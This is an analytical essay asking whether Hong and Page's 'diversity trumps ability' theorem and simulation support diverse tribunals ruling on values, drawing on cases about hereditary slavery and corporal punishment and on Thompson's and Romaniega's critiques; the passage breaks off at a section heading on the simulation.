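# Does the argument that diversity trumps ability support diverse tribunals on values?

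## What a tribunal on values would have to judge

"Diversity trumps ability" is the claim that, under certain conditions, a group of varied problem solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones. The phrase comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which supported the claim with computer simulations and a theorem. The political theorist Hélène Landemore later drew on their result to argue for including many people in political decisions. Critics, including the mathematician Abigail Thompson, replied that the mathematics is trivial or that its users misapply it.

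The dispute bears on who should sit on a body that judges moral questions. A value tribunal, as the term is used here, is a body that rules on whether a value, or a practice resting on that value, is too abhorrent to tolerate. No institution goes by that name, but human rights courts make such rulings regularly, and parliaments and ethics committees make them occasionally. This is a narrower question than whether a value is mistaken. Toleration only has a point where somebody disapproves, and people can think a practice wrong while still thinking that others should be free to follow it.

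### Two examples

Hereditary slavery looks like the easy case for a tribunal to judge. In parts of West Africa, some people still inherit slave status from their mothers because a family once owned their ancestors. *Descent-based slavery in Mali* (Davy, 2025), a study for the campaign group Anti-Slavery International, describes forced labour, violence and obstacles to owning land or going to school. Nobody has a firm count, but Temedt, a Malian association, estimates that 800,000 people in a population of around 18 million are of slave descent, of whom about 200,000 live under the direct control of "masters".

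International law allows no exception to the ban on slavery. In a call to the Malian authorities reported by UN News (2023), two United Nations experts stated the general view: "Nothing can justify slavery, whether it be culture, tradition, or religion". National laws against slavery came late in Mauritania and Mali. Mauritania outlawed slavery in 1981, the last country to do so according to Africanews' *Two Mauritania MPs jailed for accusing president of racial discrimination* (2026). It made slavery a crime only in 2007, according to *Visit to Mauritania* (2023) by Tomoya Obokata, one of the two UN experts. Mali did not specifically criminalise hereditary slavery until December 2024. Almost all governments therefore condemn the practice, but some families continue it.

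Corporal punishment of children is a different matter. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child counts any physical force meant to cause pain or discomfort, however light, as corporal punishment, including a smack. According to WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026), about 1.2 billion children undergo it at home each year, and it harms them and has no positive outcomes. Many people disagree, and WHO acknowledges that they still think it necessary even in countries that ban it. The campaign group End Corporal Punishment counts 70 states that ban it everywhere, including at home, and 105 whose governments have not committed to reform. In Northern Ireland, an attempt to abolish the legal defence of "reasonable punishment" failed in 2026, as The Christian Institute reported with approval in *NI successfully avoids proposed smacking ban*.

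A tribunal that failed to condemn hereditary slavery would discredit itself, but condemning it would show little about its judgment, since almost any other tribunal would do the same. On corporal punishment, a good tribunal could tell people something they do not already agree on, but nobody could check its answer against a consensus.

### Two ways of being wrong

A tribunal can rule a tolerable value abhorrent, which is a false exclusion, or rule an abhorrent value tolerable, which is a false toleration. Both errors are possible only if there is a standard of correctness that makes a ruling right or wrong independently of the procedure that produced it. Whether moral questions have such a standard is a separate dispute, but without one it makes no sense to say that one tribunal judges better than another.

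*Hadijatou Mani Koraou v The Republic of Niger* (2008), decided by the ECOWAS Community Court of Justice, the court of the West African regional bloc, gives a clear example of false toleration. In 1996 a tribal chief in Niger bought Hadijatou Mani, then twelve years old, for 240,000 CFA francs. She testified that her parents had also been slaves. He kept her as a servant and concubine for about nine years, gave her a certificate of liberation in 2005, and then insisted that she was still his wife. When she married another man, a criminal court sentenced her to six months for bigamy, and she spent two months in prison before an appeal court released her. Although Niger had made slavery a crime in 2003, a national judge who heard her case wrote that a free man may lawfully marry a slave woman if he cannot afford a free one. The regional court held that recognising her slave status without denouncing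 it meant accepting the crime, or at least tolerating it.

Opponents of a smacking ban fear the opposite error. The Christian Institute's *NI avoids criminalising ‘reasonable parenting decisions’* carries the argument of its deputy director, Simon Calvert, that a ban would deprive vulnerable children of care they need; the title adds the other half of the complaint, that ordinary parents would become criminals. If the Institute is right that mild smacking is tolerable, a ban is a false exclusion. (If WHO is right, the 105 uncommitted governments are committing a false toleration on a very large scale.)

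One error may do more harm than the other. False toleration harms the victims of the practice, who are often the people least able to complain, and Hadijatou Mani cannot get back the nine years she lost. False exclusion first harms those who follow the practice. With a custom as common as smacking, that means a great many people, and prosecuting them may also hurt the children. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, but it cannot undo the prosecutions.

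A little arithmetic shows how much the balance matters. Let *p* be the probability, on the tribunal's evidence, that a practice really is abhorrent. Let *T* be the cost of a false toleration and *E* the cost of a false exclusion, and count a correct ruling as costless. Tolerating the practice then has an expected cost of *pT*, and excluding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*. Exclusion is the cheaper ruling when

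*p* > *E* / (*E* + *T*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the tribunal should exclude once abhorrence is more likely than not. If a false toleration is nine times as bad as the other error, the tribunal should exclude when the chance of abhorrence is above one in ten. Two tribunals could therefore read the same evidence the same way and still rule differently, because they weigh the errors differently. A low rate of one error doesn't by itself show that a tribunal judges well, since a tribunal that banned everything would never commit a false toleration.

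### Cognitive, identity and value diversity

In ordinary speech a "diverse" group may be diverse in several respects at once, and the argument about tribunals depends on keeping them apart.

Cognitive diversity is difference in how people represent a problem and how they search for or predict answers. Hong and Page call it functional diversity, and it is the only kind in their model. For example, two sisters on a panel about corporal punishment might have the same faith and upbringing, and both want above all that children come to no harm. If one is a statistician who looks for large samples and the other is a social worker who reasons from families she has known, they differ cognitively but in no other way that matters to the panel.

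Identity diversity is difference in demographic or cultural group, such as sex, ethnicity, nationality or religion. A Malian Muslim woman and a Norwegian Lutheran man who trained in the same epidemiology department might read the studies on smacking by the same methods, care about the same outcomes and reach the same view by the same reasoning. A panel of such people would be diverse in identity but might not be diverse in how it deliberates.

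Value diversity is difference in what people think is good or right, rather than in how they pursue it. Two brothers, both lawyers with the same training and religion, could agree on every fact about smacking and on how to weigh the evidence, but still disagree about smacking because one thinks a child's bodily integrity matters more than parental authority and the other thinks the reverse.

Cognitive diversity and value diversity are seldom neatly separated in real people. A person's religion, for example, may shape both what she notices and what she values. Giving her a seat because of her identity may therefore add cognitive diversity, value diversity, both or neither, and which of these it adds is an empirical question.

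### Searching, estimating and ruling

Diversity would also have to help in different ways with different kinds of task. In a search, the group looks for a better option than the one it has. Hong and Page give the example of possible petrol engine designs, ranked by efficiency. Only one member has to find the improvement, provided the others recognise it. In an estimate, the group tries to get close to some quantity, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In a verdict, the group answers yes or no, so it has no better option to discover and no average to take, and the result depends on how many members answer correctly.

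A value tribunal does all of these, usually within one case, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil, and police officers carried out the sentence. This punishment is very different from a parent's smack, but End Corporal Punishment still lists 29 states where the law allows whipping, flogging or caning as a sentence for juveniles.

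The judges first had to find a criterion, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids "degrading" punishment without defining the word. Nearly all judicial punishment humiliates to some extent, so if any humiliation were enough, punishment as such would be illegal. The judges dismissed that reading as absurd and settled on a narrower one, in which the humiliation must reach a particular level and differ from the usual humiliation of being punished. This is a search in the sense above, because the judges tried a formula, saw which cases it got wrong and moved to a better one.

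The judges then had to estimate how severe the punishment was. The birch raised Tyrer's skin without cutting it and left him sore for about a week and a half. The judges placed this suffering below the level of torture or "inhuman" punishment, said that they could not exclude psychological harm, and gave weight to the indignity of institutionalised violence at the hands of strangers. The island's Attorney-General wanted them to weigh the deterrent effect too. His figures showed between zero and seven birchings a year from 1966 to 1977, while violent crimes averaged 35 a year at the start of that period and 56 at the end. Numbers that small could hardly settle whether birching deters anyone, but the judges' criterion made an estimate of deterrence unnecessary, because they held that no amount of it could excuse a degrading punishment.

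A tribunal on smacking might have no such escape. If its criterion depended on harm, it would have to estimate the harm, which is difficult. Much of the research that WHO summarises reports links between corporal punishment and later troubles such as depression or aggression. But WHO also lists poverty and parents' own depression and alcohol abuse among the risk factors for corporal punishment, and these could cause some of the same troubles by themselves. A statistician and a social worker might each help to judge how much of the link is due to the punishment.

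The judges in Tyrer's case ruled by six votes to one that the birching was degrading, despite strong local support for the punishment. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep it, and a petition in its favour had gathered 31,000 signatures from an electorate of about 45,000. The lone dissenter, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, was the British judge, and he based his view on the fact that the punishment fell on a juvenile. He may have seen something his colleagues missed, or he may have shared a habit of mind with the islanders. We cannot tell which from the vote count, and the same problem arises whenever a tribunal includes someone close to the practice on trial.

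The judges in Hadijatou Mani's case already had a definition of slavery from the Slavery Convention of 1926, under which a slave is a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. Niger's lawyers argued that she had been a wife and had lived more or less happily as one. They did not defend slavery. So even when everyone agrees that a kind of practice is wrong, a tribunal can find it hard to decide whether the case before it is an example.

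### The argument as a chain

With these distinctions in place, the case for diverse value tribunals can take the form of four steps:

1. Groups whose members think differently solve problems better than groups whose members think alike, and can even outdo groups of individually abler people.
2. Identity diversity supplies such differences in thinking.
3. Judging which values are abhorrent is problem solving of the relevant kind.
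4. Therefore identity-diverse tribunals judge values better.

The opening claim, which Hong and Page set out to establish, has a weaker and a stronger part. The weaker part is that cognitive diversity helps when ability is equal, which they wrote was already well accepted. Their own contribution was the stronger part, that diversity makes up for lower ability. A tribunal needs only the weaker part if it can find equally able judges from many backgrounds, but it needs the stronger part if each newcomer displaces a better judge.

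It is an empirical question whether people of different backgrounds think differently in ways that matter to the problem, and Hong and Page did not claim to have answered it. They attributed the link to advocates of diversity, granted that it "has much to recommend it", and warned that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. The University of Michigan's press release, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, also stated that diversity in their study did not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age.

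The step from problem solving to judging values is philosophical. Engineers comparing engines can agree that the more efficient design is better, and in Hong and Page's model all the problem solvers score every solution by the same rule. The two brothers on the smacking panel share no such rule. The step also assumes that a result about searching holds for estimates and verdicts, which are much of a tribunal's work.

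If any of these steps fails, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. There are also reasons besides accuracy to want a diverse bench. Hong and Page observed that public interest in diversity had long centred on fairness and representation. A tribunal on hereditary slavery that barred people of slave descent from its seats would treat them unfairly even if it ruled correctly every time. People may also have better grounds to accept a ruling on their customs as legitimate when some of the judges come from among them. These reasons don't depend on Hong and Page's argument, but they are not grounds for expecting fewer mistakes.

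A tribunal on values can make two kinds of mistakes, false exclusions and false tolerations. The question is whether the mathematics of diverse problem solving, or experiments on diverse groups, give good reason to think that a demographically or culturally diverse tribunal would make fewer or less serious mistakes than a tribunal chosen in some other way.

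## Hong and Page's model and theorem

Hong and Page introduced their question with a hiring problem. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem, and all of them do reasonably well, scoring from 60% to 90%. It could hire the top scorer, the twenty people ranked just below, or twenty people picked at random. A team of twenty will search more possibilities than one person, so the top scorer alone is probably a poor choice. The choice between the two teams is harder, because the high scorers are individually better but the random ones probably differ more in how they think. Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random team does better.

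Page found the effect by accident. In *Making the Difference*, an article adapted from his book *The Difference*, Page (2007) says he built a computer model of problem solvers for fun while he was an assistant professor at Caltech. Random groups kept beating groups of the best individuals, so he enlisted Hong to help work out which assumptions the result needed. In 1998 they circulated a version of the result in the working paper *Diversity and Optimality*.

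### How an agent searches

The model has a set *X* of possible solutions and a value function *V* that gives each solution a number. In the petrol engine example, *X* contains the possible designs and *V* gives their efficiency. The problem solvers, or agents, all use the same *V* and try to find the solution with the highest value.

A perspective is an agent's way of representing the solutions, formally a mapping *M* from *X* into the agent's internal language. A heuristic is the agent's way of searching, formally a mapping *A* from a solution, as the agent represents it, to the set of other solutions the agent will consider next.

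Page explains the difference between a perspective and a heuristic with a cook whose squash soup tastes bland. The cook sniffs the cumin, notices the curry next to it on the spice rack, and decides that curry would be wonderful. If the rack had been arranged by colour, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon. The rack's arrangement corresponds to the perspective, because it determines which spices are next to each other, and the habit of trying the neighbouring jar is the heuristic. Two cooks who differ only in their racks, or only in their habits, can make different soups.

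An agent keeps searching until nothing it considers has a higher value than the solution it already has. That solution is a local optimum for the agent, even if a better one exists somewhere else. For the theorem, Hong and Page ignored the distinction between perspectives and heuristics and described each agent by a single map φ from *X* to *X*. Here φ(*x*) is the solution where the agent stops if it starts from *x*. The agent's ability is the average value of its stopping points:

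*E*(*V*; φ, ν) = Σ *V*(φ(*x*)) ν(*x*),

where the sum runs over all solutions and ν(*x*) is the probability of starting at *x*. Every agent faces the same ν, and every solution has some chance of being the starting point.

Agents in a group can take over from one another. If one agent stops at a solution that another can improve, the search goes on. The group therefore stops only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member. This is why a group of mediocre agents can do well, as long as they get stuck at different solutions.

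### The four assumptions

Hong and Page assumed that one solution, *x**, is better than all the others, and they set its value at 1. They numbered their assumptions from zero:

- **Assumption 0.** For every *x*, *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*) and φ(φ(*x*)) = φ(*x*). An agent never makes things worse, and it gains nothing by starting again from its own stopping point.
- **Assumption 1 (difficulty).** For every agent φ there is some *x* with φ(*x*) ≠ *x**. No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
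- **Assumption 2 (diversity).** For every *x* other than *x**, there is some agent φ with φ(*x*) ≠ *x*. Wherever one agent gets stuck below the top, the pool contains another that can move on.
- **Assumption 3 (uniqueness).** Exactly one agent in the pool has the highest ability.

Hong and Page took Assumption 2 to mean that some agent can always find an improvement. This doesn't quite follow, because an agent could satisfy the assumption by moving to a different solution of equal value. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), fixes this by requiring that no two solutions have the same value. The strongest version of the argument should include her condition.

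The diversity assumption is modest in one way, since the improvement it requires can be tiny and need not reach the best solution. But it also rules out any blind spot that the whole pool shares. If every available judge would get stuck at the same mistaken view of some practice, no team of them could get past it, and the theorem would not apply.

### An example with four solutions

A small example shows how the weaker agents can win. The four solutions, A, B, C and D, have values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the search is equally likely to start at any of them. The table shows where each of three agents stops.

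| Starting point | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | C | B | A |
| B (0.5) | D | B | C |
| C (0.75) | C | D | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |
| Ability | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

The agents satisfy all four assumptions. None ever moves to a worse solution, and none reaches D from every starting point. At each of A, B and C, at least one agent can move on, and agent 1 is the single best.

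Two copies of agent 1 do no better than one. If they start at A, the first copy goes to C and stops, and the second is stuck there too. Their average is still 0.875.

Agents 2 and 3 are each worse than agent 1, but together they always reach D, so their average is 1. If they start at A, agent 2 moves to B and gets stuck, agent 3 moves from B to C and gets stuck, and agent 2 then moves from C to D. From B they need only the last two of these moves, and from C only the last.

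Agents that search differently don't always do better together, though. Agents 1 and 3 search differently, but both get stuck at C, so adding agent 3 doesn't help agent 1 and can make the result worse. If agent 3 goes first from B, it moves to C and the pair gets stuck there, whereas agent 1 would have gone straight to D. The pair then averages 0.8125, which is less than agent 1 averages alone.

The comparison also depends on having more than one copy of agent 1. If the pool held only one copy of each agent, the two best would be agents 1 and 2, who together also reach D from every starting point. A random pair could tie with them but never beat them. The theorem avoids this because the same agent can be drawn repeatedly.

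### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be the pool of distinct agents, and let μ be a probability distribution that gives each of them some chance of selection. Hong and Page drew agents independently from Φ according to μ and compared two groups of the same size, *N*₁. The random group consists of *N*₁ draws. To form the best group, they made a separate, larger draw of *N* agents and kept the *N*₁ with the highest ability.

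According to Theorem 1, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* larger than *N*₁, for which the random group outperforms the best group. The theorem establishes that suitable sizes exist, but it does not guarantee the result for a team of ten or any other size chosen in advance. The sizes that work depend on the pool and on the outcome of the draws.

The proof first shows that a random group becomes perfect if it is large enough. Let *m* be the probability of drawing the agent that is least likely to come up. Take any solution *x* other than the best one. By the diversity assumption, at least one agent can move on from *x*, so the chance that a single draw produces an agent stuck there is at most 1 − *m*. The chance that *n* draws all produce agents stuck at *x* is at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If |*X*| is the number of solutions, there are |*X*| − 1 places below the top where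 this could happen. The chance that the whole group shares a local optimum other than *x** is therefore at most

(|*X*| − 1)(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

This bound falls towards zero as the group grows, quickly enough that its sum over all group sizes is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, with probability one the group has such a shared sticking point at only finitely many sizes. Beyond some size, it therefore always reaches *x**.

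The best group, by contrast, will consist entirely of copies of the single best agent, φ*, when *N* is large enough. By the law of large numbers, the share of φ* among the *N* draws approaches μ(φ*), its probability of selection. A large enough draw will therefore contain at least *N*₁ copies of φ*, enough to fill the best group. These copies all stop at the same points, so together they do no better than one copy, which averages less than 1 by the difficulty assumption.

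To finish the proof, Hong and Page first made *N*₁ large enough for the random group to beat φ* working alone. They then made *N* at least 2*N*₁/μ(φ*), which is comfortably large enough for φ* to fill the best group.

In the four-solution example, suppose each of the three agents has a one-in-three chance of being picked at every draw, and the random group has ten members. The random group is certain to reach D unless it lacks agent 2 or consists only of agent 2, and the chance of either is about 1.7%. For the best group, the rule in the proof gives 2 × 10 ÷ ⅓ = 60 draws, which will include at least ten copies of agent 1 in all but about one case in a thousand. So the ten random agents will almost certainly average 1, and the ten best of the sixty will almost certainly average 0.875.

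If the agents are meant to be people, it seems odd for the best group to consist entirely of copies of one agent. Hong and Page called this an artefact of the simple version of the theorem, in which *X* is finite. In a more general version, which they left to a working paper, the best agents are only similar to one another. Thompson and, later, Álvaro Romaniega (2023) argue that the theorem is trivial in any case.

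### The simulation

For teams of ordinary size, the evidence comes from Hong and Page's computer simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. All the agents represented the points the same way, so they differed only in their heuristics. Each heuristic was an ordered list of three different step sizes, none longer than a limit, *l*. With *l* = 12 there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents, and with *l* = 20 there are 6,840.

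Hong and Page's illustration uses a smaller circle of 200 points and an agent with the steps 1, 4 and 11. The agent starts at point 194 and checks point 195, one place ahead. If 195 is no better, it checks 198, four places ahead. If 198 is better, the agent moves there and checks eleven places ahead, which is point 9 because the numbering restarts after 200. If point 9 is better still, the agent moves there and tries a step of one again. It stops when none of its three steps leads to an improvement. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and the agents keep taking turns until none of them can improve the result.

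In one typical run with *l* = 12, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 working alone, compared with 85.6 for ten random agents, but the random agents scored higher as a group, with 94.7 against 93.2.

Hong and Page also scored each group's diversity. They calculated the share of positions at which two heuristics have different step sizes, then averaged this over all pairs in the group. The measure is rough, because the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same steps.

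The table gives their averages over 50 trials, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Setting | Group | Performance | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, *l* = 12 | Best | 92.56 (0.020) | 70.98 (0.798) |
| | Random | 94.53 (0.007) | 90.99 (0.232) |
| 20 agents, *l* = 12 | Best | 93.78 (0.015) | 74.95 (0.425) |
| | Random | 94.72 (0.005) | 91.46 (0.066) |
| 10 agents, *l* = 20 | Best | 93.52 (0.026) | 73.69 (0.843) |
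| | Random | 96.08 (0.006) | 94.31 (0.089) |

The random group wins in every setting because it has more step sizes to try. A group stops only at a point that none of its members' steps can improve on. The best agents have fewer different step sizes among them, because some steps happen to work well on any particular circle and the agents that use those steps all score highly.

Thompson, who rejects the conclusions that Hong and Page drew from the simulation, reran it with *l* = 20. Her ten best agents had only ten different step sizes between them, while a sample random group had nineteen of the possible twenty. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, found even more overlap with *l* = 12. On one of their circles, the nine best agents had five step sizes between them, and all nine had 4 and 12.

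The same reasoning explains why the random group's lead shrinks from 1.97 points with ten agents to 0.94 with twenty. The pool still contains only 1,320 agents, so a best group of twenty has to include lower-ranked agents. This makes its heuristics somewhat more varied, and its performance rises by 1.22 points. Any given step size is missing from ten random agents only about 6% of the time, so they already have about eleven of the twelve steps, and doubling the group adds just 0.19 points. Raising *l* to 20 gives the agents more ways to differ. Both groups of ten then improve, but the random group improves more, and its lead grows to 2.56 points.

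The result also holds under other settings. Hong and Page reported similar patterns with between 200 and 10,000 points, with two to seven steps per heuristic, and with limits on step length from 6 to 20. Whether the agents worked in turn or at the same time made no apparent difference. A separate experiment, in which the agents had the same heuristics but different perspectives, gave similar results. Grim and colleagues ran their own version 1,000 times with groups of nine. The best agents averaged 92.53 and the random ones 94.82, and the random group scored higher in 97.6% of the runs. Critics of the argument therefore have a stronger case for questioning what the simulation represents than for questioning its output.

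### The limits that Hong and Page stated

Hong and Page required all the agents to be capable. The applicants in their hiring problem all score at least 60%, and in the typical run of the simulation only three points separate the best agent from the worst. The simulation therefore shows that diversity can make up for a small shortfall in ability, but not how large the shortfall could become before the random group lost. Hong and Page also wrote that an ideal group would consist of people who are both highly able and diverse.

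The group also has to be the right size. If the random group is too small, its members may still share many local optima. If the groups are too large for the pool, the best group must include varied members, as it began to do with twenty agents. A tribunal might have nine judges drawn from a few hundred qualified candidates, and the theorem does not show whether those numbers are suitable.

The model leaves out communication. Each agent picks up the previous agent's solution without effort, but real colleagues who represent a problem differently may have trouble understanding what the others have found. Hong and Page suggested that firms might therefore want people with similar perspectives and different heuristics. That suggestion is a problem for anyone who wants a culturally diverse tribunal so that its judges will see a case differently. On Hong and Page's account, these differences in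 perspective are the ones most likely to make it hard for the judges to understand one another.

The agents don't learn, either. A person who watches a colleague solve a problem can copy the method next time. Hong and Page thought that problem solvers who could learn would have reason to collect a variety of perspectives and heuristics. If so, one well-trained judge might acquire some of the variety that, in the model, comes only from adding another agent.

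Finally, the result concerns only functional diversity, and the agents have no sex, religion or nationality. Hong and Page warn that identity-diverse groups can suffer from conflict and mistrust, even where researchers had found that identity and ways of thinking go together. In the model, an extra agent can waste the group's time or send it down a worse path, as agent 3 did above, but it cannot cause conflict or mistrust.

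### How Page restated the claim

Page made much bolder claims in *The Difference* (2007, reissued by Princeton University Press in 2025). Thompson quotes him as writing there, of the claim that diversity trumps ability, "It's true, just as 1+1 = 2 is true." In *Making the Difference* he compared it to Pythagoras's theorem. He also advised that an employer choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants, provided they are all smart, should "seek out difference" rather than simply take the two hundred with the highest scores on a crude measure of ability.

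Hong and Page proved only that suitable group sizes exist if the four assumptions hold. Whether the assumptions hold for a firm's applicants, and whether two hundred is a suitable size, depends on the firm.

In the article, Page restated the conditions in everyday terms. The problem has to be hard, the people have to be smart and diverse, and the teams have to be drawn from a large pool and have more than a handful of members. Under these conditions, he wrote, a random team almost always outperforms a team of the best. This claim differs from the theorem. Page conceded in a footnote that the random team will not win if the best problem solver finds the optimum 99.9% of the time. The theorem has no such exception, because a large enough random group would eventually beat even that solver. Page's claim was about teams of ordinary size, for which he had the simulation but no proof.

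*Leveraging Diversity*, Page's slides, also claims that the diverse group "almost always outperforms the group of the best by a substantial margin", a sentence repeated in Page (2021). The replication by Grim and colleagues supports "almost always", at least for this kind of problem. "Substantial" is more doubtful, because the margins in the 2004 results are between one and three points on a scale of 100. But where the best ten scored 92.56, there was little room for improvement, and the random ten closed about a quarter of the gap to 100.

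Page qualified the claim by writing that ability still matters and that universities should not hand out places at random. *Diversity Paradoxes*, a review of the book, observes that careful readers will heed these qualifications, but casual readers could easily conclude that he had settled the argument over including more people from previously excluded groups. Page made that conclusion easier to reach by adding that diversity matters more than ability once everyone passes some threshold. The simulation fits this claim only when nobody in the pool is much better than anybody else.

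Page also made a stronger claim about identity than the 2004 paper did. He argued that people's perspectives and heuristics come from their training and experience, and that people often reason by analogy with their own lives, so diverse identities "often translate into" diverse ways of thinking. This is the second step of the case for diverse tribunals. Page offered it as a plausible generalisation about people, since the model could not establish it.

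Page argued that an employer cannot tell how people think by looking at them. He imagined an applicant with tattoos and piercings who arrives on a skateboard. A company that designs bowling shirts might consider him if he knows something about the work, but an investment firm that trades derivatives should hire someone else if he gave up mathematics in fifth grade. By the same reasoning, a tribunal on corporal punishment would gain from a judge of another nationality or religion only if she could find improvements that her colleagues would miss, and her background is weak evidence that she could.

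## Thompson's critique and the attempts to repair the model

Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, thought that Hong and Page had used mathematics to make a case for diversity look stronger than it was. She argued that their theorem is false as printed and trivial once corrected, that it has nothing to do with their simulation, and that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Some of these charges are much stronger than others.

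### The mistake in the theorem

The mistake is in the diversity assumption, which lets an agent move from a sticking point to a solution of equal value. Thompson's counterexample has four solutions, two of which tie. The table shows where each agent stops.

| Starting point | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | D | C | B |
| B (2) | B | C | B |
| C (2) | C | C | B |
| D (3) | D | D | D |
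| Ability | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

These agents satisfy every assumption that Hong and Page stated. But if the search starts at B, agent 2 moves it to C, agent 3 moves it back to B, and nobody finds D. The only move up to D is agent 1's move from A. No group can do better than agent 1 alone, so the theorem is false for this pool.

Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, and so does requiring that some agent can always find a strict improvement. Page claimed in a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the AMS*, which had published the critique, that his book already contained the second requirement. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the book instead requires that any solution below the top "is not a local optimum" for some of the agents. Page is right if a local optimum is a solution that the agent cannot improve on, because B is then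 a local optimum for all three agents and the counterexample violates the book's condition. But if a local optimum is a solution that the agent never leaves, B is not one for agent 2, so the counterexample satisfies the condition and still disproves the theorem. The 2004 paper needs the correction under either definition.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismissed the mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. He argued that a simple tie-breaking rule would fix the theorem, since shoppers who are indifferent between another apple and another orange still make it to the cashier. Romaniega explains that such a rule wouldn't fix it, because the agents would settle on B or C and still not know about D.

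This mistake matters little to the wider debate, since the corrected theorem is true. The more damaging question is how informative that theorem is.

### Is the corrected theorem trivial?

Thompson reduced the corrected theorem to a few lines. The theorem assumes that the best agent sometimes fails. Its assumptions also guarantee that all the agents together always succeed, and that several copies of an agent do no better than one. So all the agents together do better than any number of copies of the best agent. Romaniega restated this as a theorem that needs no probability theory, and compared Page's talk of mathematical truth to asserting that if *p* and *q*, then *p* and *q*.

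Any theorem follows from its assumptions, and a short proof can still draw attention to something people had overlooked. But anyone who applies this theorem has to check its assumptions, which contain almost everything of interest.

The theorem doesn't establish Page's usual explanation for the result, which is that the best problem solvers tend to think alike. In the finite version they are copies of one agent, and the more general version, according to Romaniega, assumes that they cluster around the best agent. Neither version shows whether able people actually share their blind spots.

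### Fifty copies of one agent

Thompson illustrates the role of copies with a die. Each face stands for one of six different agents, and agent 1 is the best. Group A consists of the agents picked by fifty throws, and the chance that any of the six is missing is less than one in a thousand. Group B consists of the fifty best agents from 10,000 throws. Agent 1 will come up about 1,667 times in those throws, so group B will consist of fifty copies of agent 1. (Far fewer throws would be enough. The rule in Hong and Page's proof gives 600.) Group A always finds the best solution, but group B sometimes doesn't.

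Using many copies of an agent works for algorithms, but an employer with six applicants cannot hire fifty of them. Thompson concluded that *N* and *N*₁ must both be much larger than the number of distinct agents. She is right about *N*, because the larger draw must contain enough copies of the best agent to fill a group. If each of *k* agents is equally likely to be drawn, that takes about *k* × *N*₁ draws. Her claim about *N*₁ is true of the proof, which makes the random group large enough to include even the agent least likely to be drawn. In practice, a much smaller group could succeed if many different agents could supply the same improvement. But the theorem doesn't cover that case, so an employer choosing a team of twenty from a thousand applicants cannot rely on it.

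The four-solution example used earlier also depends on copies, because its two best distinct agents always reach D. But a random team can beat the best team without any copies, provided that the ablest agents fail in the same place. This happens if we add an agent 4, which moves from A or B to C and gets stuck there. Its ability is 0.8125, so the two best agents are now 1 and 4. If they start at A, both get stuck at C, and together they average at most 0.875. Of the six possible pairs of distinct agents, the three that include agent 2 always reach D, and a pair picked at random averages more than 0.9. The theorem doesn't show which real pools are like this, so someone would have to examine the candidates to find out.

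Romaniega adds that real people with the same skills would not behave like copies of one another. In the model, a million Einsteins are no better than one, but real Einsteins would divide up the work, and each would probably do better with more time. Nine judges with identical training could at least share out the expert reports on smacking.

He also found a mistake in Hong and Page's defence of the assumption that one agent is uniquely best. They wrote that there must be a single best agent if every starting point is equally likely and no two solutions have the same value. But suppose solutions A, B, C and D are worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. If one agent moves only from C to D, and another moves only from A and B to C, both have an ability of 0.7, and together they always reach D. An exact tie like this would be a coincidence, and the theorem still holds because uniqueness is one of its assumptions.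 The stronger objection is practical. Nobody can measure ability exactly, so a group of "the best" may include quite different people whom the test cannot separate.

Romaniega further objects that the theorem does not answer the hiring question that Hong and Page began with. He says it compares the best agent, in effect working alone, with a group that is eventually almost certain to include that agent and others who can help. This is a fair description, but he goes too far in offering an example where a random group supposedly cannot win without the best agent. In it, solutions A, B, C and D are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best agent moves from A to B and from C to D, and averages 0.75. Of the other two agents, one moves only from B to C and the other only from A to B. Together they always reach at least C, and they average 0.8125 without the best agent.

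### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega proved a theorem in which ability trumps diversity, to show how much depends on the assumptions. Unlike Hong and Page's model, the theorem allows for disagreement between members. If one member makes a proposal and another immediately reverses it, the discussion ends.

His "ability" group never makes a solution worse. Its members all know the right answer from some starting points, and from every other point exactly one of them can find an improvement. His "diversity" group can offer a far wider range of improvements, but one member makes one particular solution worse. The ability group always finds the best solution, while the diversity group sometimes reverses its progress and stops short of it.

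Romaniega uses this theorem to argue that anyone who draws political conclusions from Hong and Page's theorem needs a reason to prefer their assumptions to his. He does not claim that his own theorem describes real groups. But the names he gives the groups are as misleading as the ones he criticises. His ability group still needs a member who can move on wherever the others are stuck, which is what Hong and Page called diversity. The other group loses because one member is unreliable and the rest cannot overrule that member. In Hong and Page's model, no member ever makes the group's answer worse, but judges can certainly make a ruling worse.

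### The theorem does not explain the simulation

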